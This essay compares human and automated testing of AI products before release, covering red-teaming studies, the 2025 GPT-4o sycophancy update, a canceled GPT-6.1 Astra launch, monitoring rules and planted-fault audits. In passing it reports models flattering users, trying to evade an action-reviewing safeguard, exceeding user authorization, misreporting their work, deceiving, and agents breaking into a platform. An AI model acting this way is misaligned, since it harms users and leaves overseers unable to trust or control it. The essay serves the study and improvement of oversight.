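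Software probably applies known requirements more consistently than a large group of people. That consistency is little evidence that it catches unforeseen faults, which are hard to count because when a reviewer stops a harmful launch, there is no harm to measure. The number of jobs cut also doesn't show how much capacity Meta lost unless we know the size of the risk organization. The change in authority is clearer, because product teams gained the power to launch without a human review months before the October layoffs. Even a risk team that kept all its staff would therefore have lost much of its influence.

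Outside pressure limits how far Meta can automate its reviews. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, requires Meta to review the privacy risks of product updates, and that Meta says it has invested over $8 billion in its privacy program. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union also stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. If European staff review features that software approves elsewhere, Meta could count the risks that only those staff noticed, which would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

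### What people and automated tests find

AI laboratories use people and software to look for faults before a release. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its network of outside red-teamers and its work on combining human and automated red-teaming. The company uses red-teaming to check how well a model withstands known harms and to find new ones.

In a typical automated test, one model writes prompts, the model under test responds, and an automated grader scores the responses. The laboratory can repeat the same test on every new version. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. The model produced about half as many serious warnings as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around a safeguard that reviews its actions, while the older model tried to at a rate of 5%.

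No human team could do that much testing before each release, and more testing makes rare failures more likely to appear. If a failure occurs in one of every 10,000 tasks, a run of 54,000 has a 99.5% chance of producing it at least once, while a person who tries 200 tasks has a 2% chance of seeing it. But if the grader's instructions don't cover the failure, it may occur five times in the larger run without anyone noticing. A human tester can notice a problem that nobody has identified before.

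Studies from 2025 disagree about whether automated or manual testing finds more flaws. Rob Mulla and colleagues analyzed more than 200,000 attempts at 30 AI security challenges. Automated attempts succeeded about 70% of the time and manual ones 48%, although people were often about five times faster at challenges that needed creative reasoning. Users who automate their attempts may be more skilled, which would exaggerate the advantage of automation. Each challenge also had a definite solution, so the software could check whether it had succeeded.

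Milad Nasr and colleagues tested published defenses for language models. Automated attacks defeated most of them, but people in a competition with over 500 participants defeated every defense they faced. Only one participant had to succeed against each defense, so the result doesn't show that one person outperforms the software. It also means that a small team at a laboratory may miss flaws that a large group would find. If each person had an independent 1% chance of defeating a defense, a group of 500 would succeed about 99% of the time, while a team of five would succeed about 5% of the time.

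In 2024, researchers at OpenAI explained that automated testing software rewarded for successful attacks tended to repeat one type of attack, while software that tried a wider variety often failed. They reduced this problem by also rewarding attacks that differed from earlier ones.

Automated testers have since become much more capable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November 2026 the company's strongest models were continually testing the barriers meant to contain its training runs. New faults are therefore no longer found only by people, at least in security, where software can often confirm that an attack worked.

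METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that two outside researchers had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of testing.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

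OpenAI had run automated evaluations of the model's personality and of skills such as math and coding. It had also run safety evaluations, which focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and tried the update on a small number of ordinary users. Experienced employees had spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks".

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems. It had to weigh the testers' vague objection against the good results, and it launched the update.

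The user trial was less independent of the training than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, and it believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It used the same kind of ratings to judge trials. If people tend to approve of flattery, the training will encourage it and it will look like an improvement in the trial. Review by an expert tester who dislikes flattery doesn't have this weakness.

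OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days could expose a great many people to the update.

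The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment. OpenAI largely agreed, calling the launch "the wrong call". But in its account, OpenAI didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If they feel that way about most updates, their unease is a poor reason to cancel one.

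OpenAI could instead have delayed the launch long enough to investigate. Suppose a tester suspected that the new version agreed with users too readily. The company could write 200 messages in which someone proposes a bad plan and send them to both versions. If the old version endorsed 20% of the plans and the new one 40%, the difference would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so it would be very unlikely to be chance. Once a person had thought of this test, software could run it in an afternoon.

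OpenAI already had people who sensed the problem, but no rule required anyone to follow up. More testers might have helped to name it. The company has since promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence, even when the measurements look good, and to test for sycophancy in its evaluations.

The system arguably worked, because OpenAI noticed the fault within days and reversed it. Releasing quickly and watching closely is reasonable for faults that are easy to see and undo. It works badly for a leak of private data, which no company can take back, or for harm that users enjoy and don't report.

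### The release that OpenAI canceled

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but fell short at staying within what users had authorized and telling them what work it had done. The model also showed more deception than its predecessor. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

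This is a change from 2025, when OpenAI used its evaluations of deception more to track progress than to block launches. After the GPT-4o update, it promised to treat such behavior as a reason not to release a model, and in this case it kept that promise at some commercial cost.

The two cases still aren't a reliable comparison of weak and strong testers. OpenAI was under much more scrutiny by September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The public accounts don't establish whether people or automated tests noticed the problems first. OpenAI could also describe specific failures in GPT-6.1 Astra, while the testers of GPT-4o had only a feeling. The cancellation shows that the company will stop a launch when its tests reveal specific faults, but not that it would stop one because of a tester's hunch.

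### Time, access and a recorded right to object

Companies can automate tests for faults they already know about, checks that a product team has met written requirements, and much of the search for security flaws. They can also automate a test for a new fault once a person has discovered it, as OpenAI decided to do with sycophancy. A small group of people can then spend its time on what the tests don't cover. The group needs to be permanent, because testers who know the previous versions are more likely to notice a change in tone than contractors hired for a single launch.

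The group also needs enough time. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 500 conversations, and a tester can hold 50 a day. The tester has an 18% chance of seeing it in two days and a 63% chance in ten. Ten testers could hold 1,000 conversations in two days and raise the chance to 86%, but some faults appear only after long use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, and a tester who starts fresh each time could miss this effect.

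Testers' access to a product can matter as much as the time they have to review it. In an Anthropic experiment published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective, while the fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Because only one team was restricted to conversation, the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, a laboratory that restricts its testers in this way should expect them to miss some causes of problems that testers with more access could find.

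Leaders can also ignore testers who have both. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models, but the company's leaders may reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions. It is reasonable for leaders to make the final decision, because testers are sometimes wrong and don't bear the consequences of delay. But the framework concerns severe risks such as cyberattacks, so it probably wouldn't have helped a GPT-4o tester who disliked the model's tone.

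A recorded right to object would cover such cases. The tester writes down what seems wrong and what would settle the question, and the launch waits for a fixed time while someone investigates. A leader who decides to launch anyway signs a written reason. Over time, the company learns how useful the objections are. If testers raise 40 objections, each causes a two-day delay, and ten turn out to be right, the company accepts eight days of delay for each fault it prevents. That may be too long for a new button but reasonable for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

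OpenAI adopted a stronger rule for its training runs and evaluations in August 2026. Its monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Under this rule, understaffing causes more pauses rather than more missed problems, so the company has a reason to keep enough staff. It may also feel pressure to make the software less sensitive or to dismiss alerts too quickly.

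OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a laboratory should have structured safety documentation before it continues a major reinforcement learning run. The people who want to continue the run would then have to show that it is safe, whereas for the GPT-4o update the burden of proof effectively fell on the testers.

People also need to feel safe using their right to object. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for communicating with METR, which he considered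 part of his job. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, clear written rules on what employees may tell outside evaluators would make it easier for others to speak.

OpenAI began a program of on-site testing by METR and three other outside organizations that November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. Outside testers depend less on the company for their careers, but they can still lose their access, as researchers did at Twitter.

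### Checking the testers with planted faults

A company can find out whether its testers still catch faults by secretly adding some to the product they review. Airport security systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which helps keep screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Serious faults in a product may be even rarer than the tools were in that experiment.

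Planted faults can test automated reviewers too. In 2025, Anthropic asked an AI agent to find the same hidden objective as the human teams. The agent succeeded in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when it could combine findings from many separate investigations. Another agent, built to search broadly for strange behavior, found seven of ten planted faults. These agents used models that are now far out of date, so a laboratory should repeat such tests with current models before deciding how many human reviewers it needs.

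Software engineers have long used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers are equally good at finding both kinds,

real faults in total ≈ real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults found

Suppose a company plants 20 faults, and its testers find 12 of them along with 9 real ones. They found 60% of the planted faults, so if they found the same share of the real ones, there are 15 real faults in total and six remain. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted faults, the testers' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, leaving between 2 and 14 real faults. The estimate of remaining faults will also be too low if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones, as they may be when someone has copied them from past incidents.

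A company stops a fault before release only if a tester finds and reports it and someone then delays the launch. Suppose testers find 80% of serious faults, report 75% of those, and get a delay for half of the ones they report. The company then stops 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30% of serious faults. The table assumes that testers work independently and are equally good.

| Situation | Found | Reported | Launch delayed | Faults stopped |
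|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current team | 80% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Half as many testers | 55% | 75% | 50% | 21% |
| Twice as many testers | 96% | 75% | 50% | 36% |
| Same team, more authority | 80% | 75% | 90% | 54% |

In this example, giving the testers more authority helps much more than doubling their number. A different weak point would change the answer, so the company should record how far each planted fault gets. Only a few people should know which faults are planted, and they have to remove every one before release.

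The company should start planting faults before it cuts the team, so that it can compare detection rates before and after. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50%, it needs about 36 planted faults in each period. At three a month, each period would last a year. Planting faults more often would give an answer sooner, but it may make testers unusually suspicious, much as the radiologists raised more false alarms when half of their scans showed cancer.

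Some of the planted faults should be ones that no existing test measures. For example, a company could make a test version of its model slightly too agreeable without telling the testers or the managers who approve launches. If a tester reports only that the model feels wrong, the company will learn whether anyone investigates before approving the launch.
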